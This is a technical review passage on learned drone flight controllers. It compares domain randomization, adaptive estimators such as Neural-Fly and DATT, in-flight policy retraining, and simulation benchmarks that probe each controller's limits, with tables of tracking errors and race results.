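Policies trained without randomization were among the best in simulation but failed in real flight. Varying the simulated conditions by 10% was enough to fix this, and results barely changed as the battery drained. Wider ranges mostly made the drones slower. The 5-inch drone averaged 8.7 m/s with ±10% and 7.0 m/s with ±30%. However, simulation predicted real performance better at ±30%, where reward fell by 12 to 15% between simulation and real flight, compared with about 24% at ±10%.

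Policies specialized for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other, even with ±30% variation. The two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap. For example, the smaller drone's thrust parameter had a maximum of 18.6, and the larger drone's had a minimum of 19.0. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of simulated runs on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger one.

The general policy passed fewer gates than any of the randomized specialists on the smaller drone. On the larger drone, it passed as many as the ±10% specialist but earned a lower reward. It also lost 21 to 29% of its simulated reward in real flight, so the widest randomization range did not give the smallest gap between simulated and real performance.

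Based on the height-hold argument, we would expect this policy to benefit from memory. Ferede and colleagues tried adding past commands, past states and even the true model parameters to its inputs, and found no clear improvement in simulation. They call this result unexpected and suggest that longer training or different settings might change it.

One possible explanation is that the policy already receives the rotor speeds. Whenever the drone is too low, it can command a speed slightly above the current one, and the rotors keep accelerating until the height is right, whatever the thrust coefficient. The rotors then serve as a memory, but only if the model relating commands to rotor speeds is accurate. The gates were also 1.5 m wide, so an offset of 20 or 30 cm would not necessarily matter.

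### MonoRace's wide ranges

The same group at Delft used much wider ranges for MonoRace. Bahnam and colleagues estimated the competition drone's parameters from high-speed flights, then varied each one around its estimate at the start of every episode. The policy is a small network with three layers of 64 neurons. It earns reward for progress towards the next gate and penalties for crossing a gate off-centre, turning the camera away from the gate and crashing.

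The simulator treated the drone as a point and made the gates much smaller than the real 1.5 m openings. To pass a 40 cm gate, the point had to stay within 20 cm of the centre on each axis. The real drone can be about 60 cm from the centre and still clear a real gate, so the policy trained on 40 cm gates had roughly 40 cm to spare for errors in its position estimate and for offsets like those in the height-hold example.

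The team named each policy after its fastest real time for two laps, in seconds and rounded down.

| Policy | Thrust coefficient | Top rotor speed | Other parameters | Gate width in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | ±15% | ±15% | ±20–50% | 55 cm (two gates 45 cm) |
| M17 | ±40% | ±33% | ±40–50% | 45 cm |
| M18 | ±40% | ±30% | ±40% | 50 cm |
| M19 | ±50% | ±30% | ±50% | 45 cm |
| M22 | ±50% | ±30% | ±50% | 40 cm |
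| M23 | ±50% | ±40% | ±50–55% | 40 cm |

The slower policies generally trained on wider ranges, but the ranges can't explain all of the difference in speed. M19 and M22 trained on identical ranges and finished about three seconds apart. M22 had smaller gates and a reward that gave no extra credit for progress faster than 10 m/s. M16 was retrained from M17, so it had already learned on wider ranges before the team narrowed them.

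The simulated test varied every parameter by 30%, and each policy completed about 90% of its 100 runs. This variation was within the training range for most of the policies. M16 was an exception, because its final training had varied thrust coefficient and top rotor speed only half as widely as the test did. It still succeeded in 94% of runs, perhaps because of what it had learned earlier as M17.

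M23, the most reliable policy in the real world, completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%). With so few flights, its long-run success rate could plausibly be between 75% and 95%.

### The race in Abu Dhabi

The competition took place on 11 and 12 April 2025. The organizers designed the track, built the drones, and did not let teams modify or precisely measure the track. TU Delft contrasts this with Swift's races, in which the researchers controlled the track and hardware. Bahnam told ESA (2025) that his team had to reuse crashed drones with less repair and recalibration than they wanted.

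M17 won the time trial for autonomous drones. In the knockout tournament, M17 finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and M16 finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while neither human opponent finished. MonoRace won the final, but the published results don't include a time for either drone in that race. Two of the three beaten pilots took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in the heats they finished.

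These wins are better evidence of robustness than a race in the designers' own laboratory, but the team had fitted the simulator to flights of this drone model and trained the policies on the track's layout. MonoRace's software also used a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says it had no preloaded map of the course. The team also fine-tuned the network between runs in the final tournament, according to ESA.

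During M16's fastest flight, the measured forces, torques and rotor speeds differed substantially from the model. The differences mostly stayed within the 30% bounds of the simulated test, and the drone kept flying when they went beyond them. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to the wide randomization in training. M16's training range for torques was ±45%, which may have covered the torque differences beyond 30%. Some of the differences may also have been measurement errors, since these drones' accelerometers gave wrong readings in hard manoeuvres.

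A drone can also survive a brief departure from the tested bounds much more easily than a lasting one. In the height-hold example, a 30% loss of thrust lasting a tenth of a second lowers the drone by only 1.5 cm if the controller does nothing. If the loss persists, the drone settles 42 cm low. M16's flight therefore shows that the policy tolerates brief departures, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a full flight with a damaged propeller.

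Randomization also can't prepare a policy for what the simulator leaves out. MonoRace took off first in a race between four autonomous drones but came third because it couldn't detect the others, and it flew into one of the slower drones it had caught up with. Sensing errors can be just as hard to prepare for. Swift's baseline trained with randomization could not finish a lap when its state estimate drifted.

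### When randomization makes flight worse

Chen and colleagues tested randomization on a real Crazyflie flying a figure-eight at up to 1.6 m/s. They first measured the drone's mass, inertia, thrust coefficient and motor time constant. A policy trained on these values, without randomization, had an average horizontal error of 2.8 cm. They then changed one parameter at a time, either varying it around the measured value or first setting it 30% too high.

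| Parameter | Measured, ±10% | Measured, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, then ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 cm | 6.6 cm | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |

Randomizing a well-measured parameter made tracking worse in every case. Randomization did help when the thrust coefficient was wrong, cutting the error from 10.7 to 3.5 cm. But the policy trained with the wrong mass still couldn't fly the real drone, even though the true mass was 77% of the wrong value and so lay inside the ±30% training range.

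Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the team flew only one trained policy for each setting. Randomizing around the wrong thrust coefficient gave a smaller error than randomizing just as widely around the correct one, which is hard to explain except by chance. The figures also leave out height errors, which a wrong thrust coefficient should worsen most, judging by the height-hold example.

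Other training choices mattered at least as much. On a faster figure-eight, penalizing changes between successive commands gave an error of 5.1 cm, compared with 11 cm for the best alternative penalty. Adding a filter after training to smooth the commands failed at every speed. Describing attitude with a rotation matrix worked much better in simulation than using a quaternion, a four-number representation that is harder for networks to learn from. Larger training batches improved real flights even after simulated results had stopped improving.

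Chen and colleagues got their best result without randomization, while Ferede and colleagues' unrandomized policies failed. Differences in speed and control could explain this. Chen's Crazyflie flew slowly, and a conventional inner controller corrected errors in its rotation. Ferede's racing drones flew several times faster under policies that commanded the motors directly, so errors in the modelled motors and torques had more effect.

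Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, trained motor-level policies for a more powerful Crazyflie and recommend varying its parameters by 10 to 20%. Too little variation mainly reduced height accuracy, as the height-hold example would suggest, while too much made control worse overall. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives similar general advice, which is to measure the important parameters as well as possible and then randomize over the remaining uncertainty.

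The evidence that wider randomization ranges make controllers cautious is stronger than the evidence that they cause oscillation. Ferede and colleagues measured a clear loss of speed with wider ranges, whereas Chen and colleagues found only slightly more variation between flights. The delay calculation shows how a controller that tries to stay precise across a wide range could start to oscillate, but training can also produce a controller that avoids this by accepting larger offsets or flying more slowly.

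Policies trained with wide randomization can still fly precisely. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with many kinds of randomization. Using only onboard sensors, it flew a real drone through tilted gaps that left 5 cm on each side. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at roll angles up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper ones. The network's memory helped when the gap left the camera's view just before the drone reached it. In failed flights, the drone usually hit the edge of the gap with its upper side. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a direct velocity measurement.

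## Adapting to new conditions during flight

Adaptation is a change in a controller's behaviour during flight in response to measured conditions. For example, a controller can detect a weak battery by comparing a thrust command with the acceleration that follows, and then command more thrust. A residual model fitted before take-off can't do this. An adaptive controller only has to suit the drone it is flying and the air around it, while a policy trained on randomized physics, with no memory and no measurement of the disturbance, has to fly every drone in its training range the same way.

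Adaptive controllers differ in what changes during flight. Some keep a running estimate of the disturbance and pass it to a fixed controller. Others use a recurrent network, whose memory changes while its weights stay the same. The slowest and most flexible designs retrain the network while the drone is in the air.

### Wind force as a weighted sum

Neural-Fly, developed at the California Institute of Technology, estimates the force of the wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, model this force as

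f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w)

where x stands for the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, and w for the wind. φ is a neural network that turns x into a set of basis functions, and a is a list of 12 coefficients. In flight the network stays fixed and only the coefficients change.

A drone flying at speed v into a headwind of speed u shows why this split is useful. If drag grows with the square of the airspeed, then

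drag = c(v + u)² = c · v² + 2cu · v + cu² · 1

The basis functions are v², v and 1, where v is the drone's ground velocity, and their coefficients depend only on the wind. If the drone flies back and forth at 2 m/s, against and with a steady 8 m/s wind, its airspeed alternates between 10 and 6 m/s. The drag changes by a factor of 2.8, but the coefficients stay constant. An estimator that tracks the force directly always lags slightly behind these changes, while one that uses the basis functions only has to estimate the constant coefficients.

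To train φ, O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg drone along random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. These 12 minutes of flight produced 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. A drone leans into the wind, so φ could have learned to identify the wind speed from the drone's tilt instead of learning how the force depends on motion. To prevent this, they trained a second network to predict from φ's output which wind speed each sample came from, and penalized φ for making this prediction easier.

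During flight, the coefficients follow the rule

da/dt = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured force and s combines the errors in position and velocity. The first term pulls the coefficients back towards zero, the second reduces the error in the predicted force, and the third responds to the tracking error. P controls how fast each coefficient changes, and R accounts for noise and modelling errors. A conventional feedback controller then subtracts the predicted force φa from its command. The network never issues commands, so Neural-Fly is not a policy, and it trained on real flights without a simulator.

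### Wind-tunnel tests up to 12.1 m/s

O'Connell and colleagues flew Neural-Fly and several other controllers around a figure-eight 2.5 m wide, at 6.28 seconds a lap. The table gives the mean tracking error over six laps, in centimetres.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 6.1 to 10.9 m/s, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
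| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly with constant basis functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 adaptive control estimates the disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured velocity. Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every test, even in winds twice as strong as those in its training data. But its lead over dynamic inversion shrank from 54% in still air to 35% at 8.5 m/s and 14% at 12.1 m/s, so the learned basis functions seem to have helped least in the wind furthest from the training data. The functions transferred well between aircraft, since a network trained on a 1.4 kg drone of a different shape did almost as well.

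The varying wind was a mild test of gusts because its speed never changed by more than 2.4 m/s in a second. Each wind cycle also lasted 6.28 seconds, exactly the time of one lap, so the drone may have flown through much the same wind at the same point on every lap.

Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 cm outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to about 17 km/h. There was no motion capture, so this figure probably comes from the drone's own state estimate and would leave out any error in that estimate.

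O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it falls below a bound. The bound grows with the error in the learned model, the measurement noise, the size of the coefficients and how fast they change, so the guarantee is weakest in gusty wind. The proof assumes that the rotors can produce whatever force the controller commands, and the team left flight near the rotors' limits to later work.

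### Giving a policy the estimate

DATT (deep adaptive trajectory tracking) uses a similar idea with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *DATT*, pushed the simulated drone with random forces equivalent to accelerations of up to 3.5 m/s² and gave the policy the true disturbance as an input. On the real drone, an L1 estimator supplies this input. Its update is roughly

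disturbance ≈ (measured velocity − predicted velocity) / Δt

where the disturbance is expressed as an acceleration and Δt is the time step of 0.02 seconds. If the drone gains 0.02 m/s more than predicted in one step, something is pushing it at 1 m/s². An error of only 1 cm/s in the measured velocity would look like a push of 0.5 m/s², so the estimator smooths its output, which delays it.

DATT flew a 40 g Crazyflie with a cardboard plate hanging beneath it in wind from three fans. On a path with sharp corners, the drone crashed when the disturbance estimate was fixed at zero. With the estimator running, DATT's mean error was 16 cm, compared with 24 cm for model predictive control using the same estimator. On smooth paths, both conventional adaptive controllers had errors of about 18 cm. DATT's error was 11.8 cm without the estimate and 9.5 cm with it, so most of its advantage on those paths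 came from the learned policy rather than from adaptation.

Huang and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the disturbance from the last 50 steps. In simulation it gave slightly smaller errors than the L1 estimator (5.5 against 6.2 cm), but on the real drone its errors were about 20% larger. A learned estimator has its own sim-to-real gap, because the drone's real motion differs from the simulated motion the estimator was trained on.

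Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), a separate group at the University of Michigan, later compared their own method with DATT in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*. Their method models the disturbance as a sum of 25 random waves and updates both the waves' coefficients and a shared width parameter in flight. In simulation, its errors were 60 to 70% lower than DATT's. On a real Crazyflie, they were only about 10% lower, in tests with wind, a hanging payload and a box that the drone repeatedly flew over.

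One reason may be that noisy real data forced the Michigan team to slow their controller's adaptation. They cut the size of each update to a fifth of the value used in simulation to avoid aggressive behaviour. Switching off adaptation more than doubled the error with the hanging payload (from 6.7 to 15.2 cm) and on the course over the box (from 6.4 to 14.4 cm), but raised it only from 8.8 to 10.8 cm in wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s.

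### Payloads and a controller that oscillated

Some designs, such as Al Tasim and Sun's, estimate the wind itself. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues at Texas A&M University instead estimate the force and torque on the drone, whatever their cause. A recurrent network takes the last 64 steps of motion, policy commands and motor signals, and outputs the three components of each. It needs the motor signals because the policy's thrust-and-rate commands don't show when a motor is lagging or has reached its limit.

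On the real drone, the network estimated a disturbance even when there was none. This error was nearly constant, so data from three short flights were enough to correct it. The software also adds up the height error over time and includes the total in the estimated vertical force. This compensates for a draining battery, much like the integral term in a PID controller.

The team hovered a 31.5 g Crazyflie with payloads attached at its centre. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres and each payload as a percentage of the drone's mass.

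| Controller | No payload | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without disturbances | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Trained on random disturbances | 11.1 | Not flown | Not flown | Not flown |
| Adaptive, using the calculated disturbance | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive, using the estimated disturbance | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The controller trained on random disturbances oscillated so badly without a payload that Saj and colleagues considered tests with added weight unsafe. Its training range was reasonable for these tests, since the random forces reached 0.1 newtons on each axis and the 25% payload weighs 0.08 newtons. The team suggests that the controller learned to react strongly to anything that might be a disturbance, including sensor noise. But they flew only one such controller, with one set of ranges, and randomized policies from other groups have flown smoothly.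 The result suggests caution about this way of randomizing but is weak evidence against randomization in general.

Adaptation to payloads explains only part of the adaptive controller's lead. With no payload, it was already three times as accurate as the basic controller, which was trained without disturbances and had no calibration flights or height correction. The growth in each controller's error is a better measure of adaptation. As the payload rose to 25%, the basic controller's error more than doubled, while the adaptive controller's rose by 0.6 cm. The adaptive controller also stayed within 4 cm when the team attached weights of up to 11% of the drone's mass to the end of one arm.

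A swinging payload was harder to handle. With a 4.7 g weight hanging from a short thread, the adaptive controller's error on a figure-eight rose from 5.5 cm at 15 seconds per lap to 14.1 cm at 3 seconds per lap, and the drone fell 0.1 seconds behind its target. This test included no other controllers.

The thread was as long as one of the drone's arms, about 4 cm, so the payload would swing roughly 2.5 times a second. The software averages the last 32 estimates before passing the result to the policy. If the network runs at the policy's rate of 50 steps a second, the average spans 0.64 seconds, which is longer than one full swing. Averaging would then mostly remove the swing from the estimate, and the policy would have to handle the swing through ordinary feedback.

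The estimates also depend on each motor signal producing the same thrust as before, so Saj and colleagues expect the estimates to be less accurate when motors wear unevenly.

### A memory that identifies the drone

*RAPTOR* uses a recurrent policy network without a separate estimator. The network has only 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers. At each step, it updates this memory from the latest observation and its previous command.

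Jonas Eschmann, Dario Albani and Giuseppe Loianno first tried to train one recurrent policy directly with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would work. They then generated 1,000 physically plausible quadrotors and trained a separate teacher policy for each. Training each teacher took 31 minutes on one processor core. The teachers received information that most real drones lack, including the true rotor speeds and the external force.

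A single student policy then flew all 1,000 simulated drones. At each step, the teacher for that drone supplied the command it would have given, and training reduced the squared difference between that command and the student's. The student received no information about which drone it was flying, so to match the teachers it had to infer the drone's properties from how the drone responded.

The team checked whether the memory held this information by fitting a linear formula that predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers. On simulated flights left out of the fit, the formula explained 95% of the variation in this ratio.

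They then flew the policy on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, without retraining it for any of them.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Figure-eights at 5.5 seconds a lap | Root-mean-square error of 17 to 29 cm |
| Outdoor wind of about 7 m/s, gusting to 10 m/s | No sign of instability at up to 10 m/s over the ground |
| One, two or three of the four propellers replaced with a different type | Stable, and followed trajectories |
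| 600 g payload | Followed trajectories |
| 1.2 kg payload, 2.4 kg at take-off | Hovered |
| Hard blow from below | Recovered from a tilt of more than 90 degrees, but lost height |
| Simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 | Stable, with a large height error |

The policy lost little accuracy by covering so many drones. On a Crazyflie, its error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy the same team had trained specifically for that drone. The test with mismatched propellers is the most informative of the real tests, because every drone in training had four identical rotors. The outdoor result is less precise, since the team reported stability but no tracking error.

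The policy never fully corrected the height of the simulated drone, whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the training maximum of 5. When the team limited the ratio to 5, the drone tracked well. The integral term of a PID controller would remove such a height error on any drone with thrust to spare, but a recurrent network's memory does so only to the extent that the network learned to in training.

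Some of the real drones bobbed slowly up and down, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy uses changes in velocity to estimate how strongly the drone responds to a command, so a late measurement distorts that estimate.

Other groups have trained policies that adapt from recent flight history. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidya and Keshavan (2025) use the last 50 steps and report errors below 5 cm at up to 2 m/s on a real Crazyflie. They trained with wind of up to 2 m/s, so stronger wind would be outside the training range. In *MAVEN* (2026), a drone flew the same seven-waypoint course three times without landing, and the team attached magnets between runs to change its mass. MAVEN also flew fast with reduced thrust.

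### Retraining the policy in the air

Pan and colleagues change the policy's weights during flight. Their residual model, which they refit every three seconds, corrects a simulator running on a workstation. Every five seconds, the workstation retrains the policy in that simulator for about 1.5 seconds, and the drone then flies with the new version.

Training can be this short because the simulator is differentiable, which means the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. PPO has to estimate that effect from many trials. Each update uses 45,000 simulated steps, compared with the 20 million that the team used to train DATT.

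They compared the three methods in a detailed simulator in which a constant force pushed the drone. The third method was model predictive control with the same L1 estimator as DATT. They had trained DATT on disturbances of up to 1 m/s² on each axis, and they tested it at 0.5 m/s² and, deliberately outside the training range, at 2 m/s². The table gives the mean errors in centimetres.

| Task | Push on each axis | DATT | Predictive control | Retrained policy |
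|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0.5 m/s² | 0.9 | 13.4 | 0.8 |
| Hover | 2 m/s² | 23.1 | 55.2 | 10.5 |
| Circle | 0.5 m/s² | 4.0 | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Circle | 2 m/s² | Crash | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Figure-eight | 0.5 m/s² | 8.2 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Figure-eight | 2 m/s² | Crash | 28.1 | 13.7 |

DATT was accurate within its training range, where its error on the circle was less than a third of the retrained policy's. Outside that range, it hovered much less accurately and crashed on both moving tasks.

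The crashes most likely happened because the policy had never trained with disturbance inputs as large as the ones it received. Lack of thrust doesn't explain them, since hovering against the stronger push takes thrust of at most 1.24 times the drone's weight, and predictive control flew both paths without crashing. Predictive control also used the same kind of estimator, so the estimator is a less likely cause than the policy. Measuring a new condition correctly is of little use if the policy hasn't learned how to respond to it.

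DATT might have handled the 2 m/s² push in this test if it had been trained on a wider range of disturbances. Huang and colleagues originally trained it on disturbances of up to 3.5 m/s², but Pan and colleagues chose a narrower range. They report that wider ranges made DATT learn more slowly and earn lower rewards. A designer can therefore widen the range, with some loss of accuracy, but has to choose it before the flight.

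The test also suited the retrained policy. The push never changed, and for the circle and figure-eight, the team averaged the error over only the last 10 seconds of a 60-second flight, after the policy had had time for several updates. The scores therefore leave out the errors it made while it was learning.

In real flights, Pan and colleagues attached a stand under a small quadrotor, raising its mass from 190 to 260 g, and then aimed a fan at it. The policy took two or three updates to compensate, which is 10 to 15 seconds. They did not test DATT in these flights.

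### Speeding up as the model improves

Ren and colleagues, from the same Zurich laboratory, extended this method to fast flight in 2026. Their residual model also corrects errors in the drone's rotation. Each simulated flight is short and starts from a state that the real drone has just been in, to keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in the model.

The system also adjusts the speed of the reference trajectory, raising it while the predicted tracking error stays well below a set limit and lowering it when the error approaches that limit. Within about 100 seconds of real flight, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s on a straight shuttle run and from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s on a figure-eight. By then, the policy was repeatedly commanding the maximum rotation rate of 6 rad/s, which was a software limit below what the rotors could achieve.

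The team also clipped the propeller tips, attached a 60 g payload to the 192 g drone, and then did both. In each case, the tracking error was large at first and dropped sharply after one update. The drone then sped up again, but remained slower than it had been when intact. A better model can't restore lost thrust, so slowing the trajectory is the right response. In another test, the drone cut its time on an inspection route past a fan from 12 to 7 seconds.

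Ren and colleagues compared their system only with versions of itself, because they knew of no other method that learns in real flight at the drone's limits. In a simulated 5 m/s wind, the full system reached 6.8 m/s, compared with 4.7 m/s without the residual model.

Each update takes about nine seconds. On the fastest figure-eight, the drone completes more than three laps in that time.

### When the correction arrives too late

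Suppose a disturbance rises and falls smoothly with period P, and a controller cancels it perfectly but with a delay T. The remaining disturbance, as a multiple of the original, has a size of

2 sin(πT / P)

This is below 1 only if P is more than six times T. If the disturbance varies faster, the delayed correction makes it worse.

O'Connell and colleagues measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds in Neural-Fly's software and communication. By this formula, a 30-millisecond delay is short enough for disturbances with periods above 0.18 seconds, although the time the drone needs to tilt adds to the delay. Averaging 32 values at 50 steps a second delays an estimate by about 0.3 seconds, which raises the minimum period to 1.8 seconds. Retraining doesn't follow the formula exactly because it uses several seconds of data at once, but with five seconds between updates, the minimum would be about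 30 seconds.

Retraining during flight suits lasting changes, such as a new payload, a damaged propeller or a steady wind. A two-second gust ends before the next update, and the policy may then train on data from wind that is no longer blowing. Until that update, the drone depends on ordinary feedback from its position and velocity.

### Saturated rotors and unstable learning

An estimator can also fail when the rotors reach their limit. Suppose a policy commands 16 newtons of thrust but the rotors can supply only 13.5. If the estimator uses the commanded thrust in its calculation, it counts the missing 2.5 newtons as a downward disturbance. The policy adds 2.5 newtons to its command, the actual thrust stays the same, and the estimate grows to 5 newtons. If the drone then drops its payload, it will shoot upwards until the estimate comes down. Designers can prevent this by capping the estimate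 or measuring the rotor speeds.

Adaptation can become unstable even when the drone has thrust to spare. Steady flight reveals little about how the drone would respond to other manoeuvres, so some coefficients can drift without causing visible errors. When the drone then begins a different manoeuvre, the wrong values can cause a sudden burst of oscillation. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may be prone to this, although they did not observe it. Their method also does not handle coefficients outside the training range. Neural-Fly reduces the risk of drift by constantly pulling its coefficients back towards zero.

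Retraining adds another feedback loop, because the policy determines which data the next residual model learns from. A biased model can produce a worse policy, which then collects worse data. Pan and colleagues call this dependence a limitation. They average three residual networks to reduce the effect of limited data. Their policy that uses image features adapted less stably than the one that uses a state estimate, and had about twice the hover error under the strongest push.

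Changing fewer parameters is another option. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a system that updates only 100 parameters, equal to about 1% of its network's weights. The network predicts the drone's motion for a predictive controller, so each update takes effect without retraining a policy. When a payload raised a real drone's mass by 35%, adaptation reduced tracking errors by 15 to 26%, except for heading errors, which barely changed.

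### Motion capture and off-board computers

The most flexible methods have also had the most help from laboratory equipment.

| System | What changes in flight | Source of position | Main computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell and colleagues (Neural-Fly) | Force coefficients | Motion capture, or satellite positioning outdoors | On board |
| Huang and colleagues (DATT) | Force estimate | Motion capture | Off board |
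| Saj and colleagues | Force and torque estimates | Onboard optical flow and distance sensors | Off board |
| *RAPTOR* | Network memory | Motion capture on some indoor drones, onboard estimate outdoors | On board |
| Pan and colleagues | Residual model and policy weights | Motion capture | Off board |
| Ren and colleagues | Residual model, policy weights and trajectory speed | Motion capture | Off board |

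The need for an off-board computer is partly an engineering problem, since small processors keep getting faster, but it also makes the drone depend on a radio link. Motion capture is harder to replace because all these methods infer the disturbance from the drone's measured motion, so they can mistake an error in the state estimate for a push. For example, if a saturated accelerometer corrupts the velocity estimate, the controller may tilt the drone to resist a force that doesn't exist.

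Neural-Fly's outdoor error was about twice its indoor error in similar wind, which gives some idea of how much a less accurate position increases error. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an accurate state estimate with little delay, although fast flight makes sensing noisier and slower. Their system already limits the drone's speed based on tracking error, and they suggest also limiting it to what the sensors can handle.

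## Finding a controller's limits in simulation

Simulation is well suited to finding a controller's limits because it allows thousands of flights in conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to arrange in reality. Many evaluations can't find these limits because they draw their test conditions from the training distribution. Each test flight has new wind and noise, but both stay within the training range.

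### Why more flights inside the range don't help

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of flights inside its training range and 60% of flights outside it, and that 3% of real flights take place outside. Its overall failure rate is

0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 60% ≈ 2.8%

A test that samples only the training range gives a failure rate of about 1%, but nearly two-thirds of the real failures happen in conditions outside that range.

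Running more flights narrows the confidence interval but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true failure rate of 2.8%. Ten failures in 1,000 flights give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and 1,000 failures in 100,000 flights give 0.94% to 1.06%.

The test result would also be the same whatever happened outside the training range. The policy's overall failure rate would be 0.97% if it never failed there and 3.97% if it always did. To estimate the overall rate more precisely, the designer needs to know how often the drone will leave the range, which weather records and flight logs can help to estimate, and how often it fails when it does. Only tests that deliberately leave the range can measure the failure rate there. Extrapolating from results inside the range is risky because performance can collapse suddenly, as when DATT crashed under a push twice as strong as any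 in its training.

### Raising one disturbance until the drone fails

The simplest test of a controller's limits increases one disturbance in steps and records the level at which the controller starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues automated this in their test suite, AdaptiveQuadBench.

| Disturbance | How the suite models it | What the search increases |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Turbulence around a set average speed | Gust strength |
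| Payload | A point mass, attached or removed at a random moment | Payload mass |
| Uneven rotors | Each rotor's thrust multiplied by a random factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ | δ |
| Constant push or twist | A fixed force or torque | Its size |
| Delay | Commands take effect late, but sensor readings arrive on time | The delay |
| Wrong model | The controller's model describes a larger or smaller drone | The difference in size |

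For the wrong-model test, the suite changes the drone's properties together. Making the arms s times as long multiplies the drag by s², the mass by s³ and the inertia by s⁵, so a model with 20% longer arms has 1.7 times the mass and 2.5 times the inertia. The suite then randomly varies each property by up to 20%.

A flight fails if the drone is ever more than 5 m from its target position. The search stops when the success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%, or when the disturbance reaches a preset maximum. The suite also searches for the longest delay at which the drone can still complete a trajectory within a chosen error. On a circular path, the geometric controller tolerated a delay of 60 milliseconds and became unstable at 70.

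Zhang and colleagues published examples for seven controllers. All seven completed every flight when there were no disturbances.

| Controller | Position error, no disturbance | Wind up to 5 m/s | Payload up to 200% of the drone's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 7.4 cm | No failures | Much worse as payload rose |
| Geometric, adaptive | 6.5 cm | Not reported | Not reported |
| Geometric with L1 adaptation | 4.8 cm | Not reported | Not reported |
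| Predictive control | 4.0 cm | No failures | Not reported |
| Predictive control with L1 adaptation | 3.5 cm | No failures | Not reported |
| Adaptive dynamic inversion | 3.0 cm | Not reported | High success rate |
| Learned, adaptive | 4.6 cm | Not reported | High success rate |

The learned controller, from *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), had a heading error of 14 degrees even without disturbances, while the other controllers' errors stayed below 1 degree. Only the geometric controller has a result in all three columns, so the table isn't enough to rank the controllers overall.

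The wind test did not find a limit, because all three controllers still completed every flight at the search's preset maximum of 5 m/s, although their errors had grown. According to the hover formula given earlier, this drone's rotors could hold it in place in a steady wind of about 48 m/s.

The payload test gets closer to the drone's physical limit. The drone and a payload of twice its mass together weigh 22.1 newtons, or 72% of the drone's maximum thrust. Since two of the controllers kept flying reliably, lack of thrust can't explain most of the geometric controller's difficulty.

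The stopping rule can overstate a controller's limit because the search raises the top of a range instead of testing one value at a time. Suppose a controller succeeds with every payload up to 50% of the drone's mass and fails with anything heavier. If the suite draws payloads evenly between zero and a maximum of 200%, a quarter of the flights still succeed. The success rate doesn't fall to 10% until the maximum reaches 500%, ten times the true limit. Sorting the flights by their actual payload would reveal the limit.

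The 5 m criterion also means that the success rate measures loss of control rather than accuracy. A racing drone with 60 cm of clearance would hit the gate long before the suite counted the flight as a failure. Zhang and colleagues let users choose a smaller limit for the delay test and suggest 0.5 m for very small drones.

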